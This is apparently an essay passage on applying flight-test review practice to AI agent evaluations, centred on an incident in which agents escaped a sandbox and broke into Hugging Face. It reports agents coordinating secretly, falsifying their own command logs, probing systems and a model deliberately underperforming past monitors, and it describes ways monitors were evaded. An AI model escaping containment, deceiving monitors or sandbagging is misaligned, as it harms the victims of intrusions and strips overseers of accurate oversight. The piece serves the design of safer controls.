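| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Another alert starts the investigation that uncovers the break-in |

Under the Air Force's rule, the discovery on 27 June would have paused the evaluation until independent reviewers had seen a written account of it and the approver had signed. The reviewers might have accepted the same repairs and let the agents continue. But the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board, and with a written account, someone who could ask why the agents were cooperating at all would have known about it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve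 a restart. Whoever approves a restart should come from outside the team.

Models probably surprise their developers much more often than aircraft surprise test crews, so a hold after every odd result would stop most research. The rule needs a short list of triggers, such as an agent leaving its workspace, contacting agents it was not supposed to work with, or tampering with a monitor. Unrelated runs could continue, as unrelated test points do at Edwards.

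Dropped tests need similar attention. The Air Force Test Center treats deleting a test point as a minor change if an expert has confirmed from early results that the point is unnecessary, and if it isn't part of the safety build-up. An AI team should have to meet the same conditions before treating a dropped test as minor, and should list missing safeguards as well as missing tests. OpenAI had monitors on most of its internal coding agents but not on the evaluations that led to the break-in. Such a list would have made that gap easy to see.

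A team can also complete a test and learn almost nothing from it, because a model may recognise the evaluation and behave differently, whereas an aircraft doesn't handle better when engineers are watching. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI found its Astra model could, when prompted, deliberately underperform in ways that monitors designed to detect this failed to catch.

A review board can't solve this problem, but it can ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as logs of the model's ordinary work and versions of the model saved during training. If bad behaviour rises and then suddenly disappears between two versions, the developer should find out whether the model has improved or only learned to hide it. The board can also widen the model's access in small steps, so that a misleading test does less damage.

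### Stopping a running model

An AI agent is easier to stop than an aircraft in one respect, because it doesn't have to land first. But a pilot who aborts a manoeuvre can return to the familiar condition of level flight, while a halted agent may leave behind a half-finished change to an important system, stolen passwords that still work, or other agents that are still running. The developer therefore has to create a safe state in advance, for example by making the agent's work reversible and letting its credentials expire unless a monitor renews them. If the monitor fails, the agent then loses its access instead of continuing unwatched.

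OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That would probably have been fast enough in July, because the company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But a swarm can do a lot in half an hour, since the agent that wrote "GO" allowed only six minutes.

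It is safer to suspend a flagged agent automatically and investigate afterwards. If 10,000 agents are running and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them each day, ten will be suspended daily. That is tolerable if they can resume where they left off. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

Monitors are less trustworthy than an aircraft's telemetry, though. In a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that changing a single setting could make the company's system misclassify agents' activity, so that much of it would probably go unmonitored. Charnock and colleagues cite METR's finding that monitors caught 80% of bad behaviour on average when they could read a model's reasoning, and 52% when they couldn't. In the July incident, agents falsified the record of their own commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts that investigators reviewed, which no test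 aircraft does to its telemetry. Monitors therefore also need evidence that the model can't edit, such as network logs on a separate machine.

Monitoring also has to cover whole sequences of actions, not just individual forbidden ones, because a long task can go wrong through a series of steps that each look harmless. OpenAI added this kind of monitoring before it restored limited access to its long-running model.

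Some problems may never trigger an alarm. During a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the break-in, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems gradually became more common, and OpenAI noticed the trend only afterwards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that no single checkpoint captures the combined risk once an AI system can run other systems, change their code and start training runs.

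The power to abort is little use against a danger that builds up over months. Approvals that expire are a better defence, because somebody has to review the accumulated evidence before renewing them. The Air Force reviews its safety plans at least every three years, which is far too slow for AI. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous outside assessment, with public reports at least every quarter. A developer could renew its approvals on the same schedule.

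### Sharing what went wrong

In the weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An earlier report from any of the three companies would have given the other two a reason to check their sandboxes, though it might not have prevented their incidents.

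Public databases can't fill this role yet. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they contain only what is already public or what somebody volunteers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

Aviation offers a way to collect more incident reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a system that NASA runs for the FAA to gather confidential reports of safety incidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws two more lessons from aviation, to separate reporting from liability and to keep investigators independent of both companies and regulators. Confidentiality would encourage developers to admit near misses, but it makes less sense for actual break-ins, because the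 victims need to know what happened.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting reports doesn't by itself reduce risk, and that analysis of causes is still at an early stage. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. Its own investigators couldn't query the model behind the July break-in. A useful record would name the control that failed, so that other developers could check their own worksheets for it. The record could omit details of a security hole until the affected companies had fixed it.

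### Would a lighter process be enough?

Better engineering might have prevented the July break-in without any review board. OpenAI found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Monitors and sandboxes also work as fast as the agents, while a board takes days. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, and a delay at a careful developer may help a less careful competitor. Even in flight testing, there is little evidence that review boards reduce accidents.

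These are good reasons to keep the board small and its reviews short, but they don't show that a developer can do without a board. When the agents broke out, OpenAI already had effective monitors but wasn't running them on those evaluations. An outsider going through the worksheet could have discovered this by asking one question.

Most internal uses wouldn't need a board meeting. The Air Force Test Center allows electronic reviews for simpler, lower-risk tests, in which the reviewers read the package separately. A developer could do the same for a model that summarises documents and can't take actions. The board would also have to approve types of work rather than individual tasks, because there would be too many tasks for any committee to review. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*.

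A more capable model should go to the full board even if it gets the same tools and permissions as the previous one. This is the hardest case for a lighter process, because the change looks like a routine upgrade and two reviewers might approve it in an afternoon. OpenAI's sandbox had contained earlier models, which gave up on posting to GitHub, but the new one got out in an hour.
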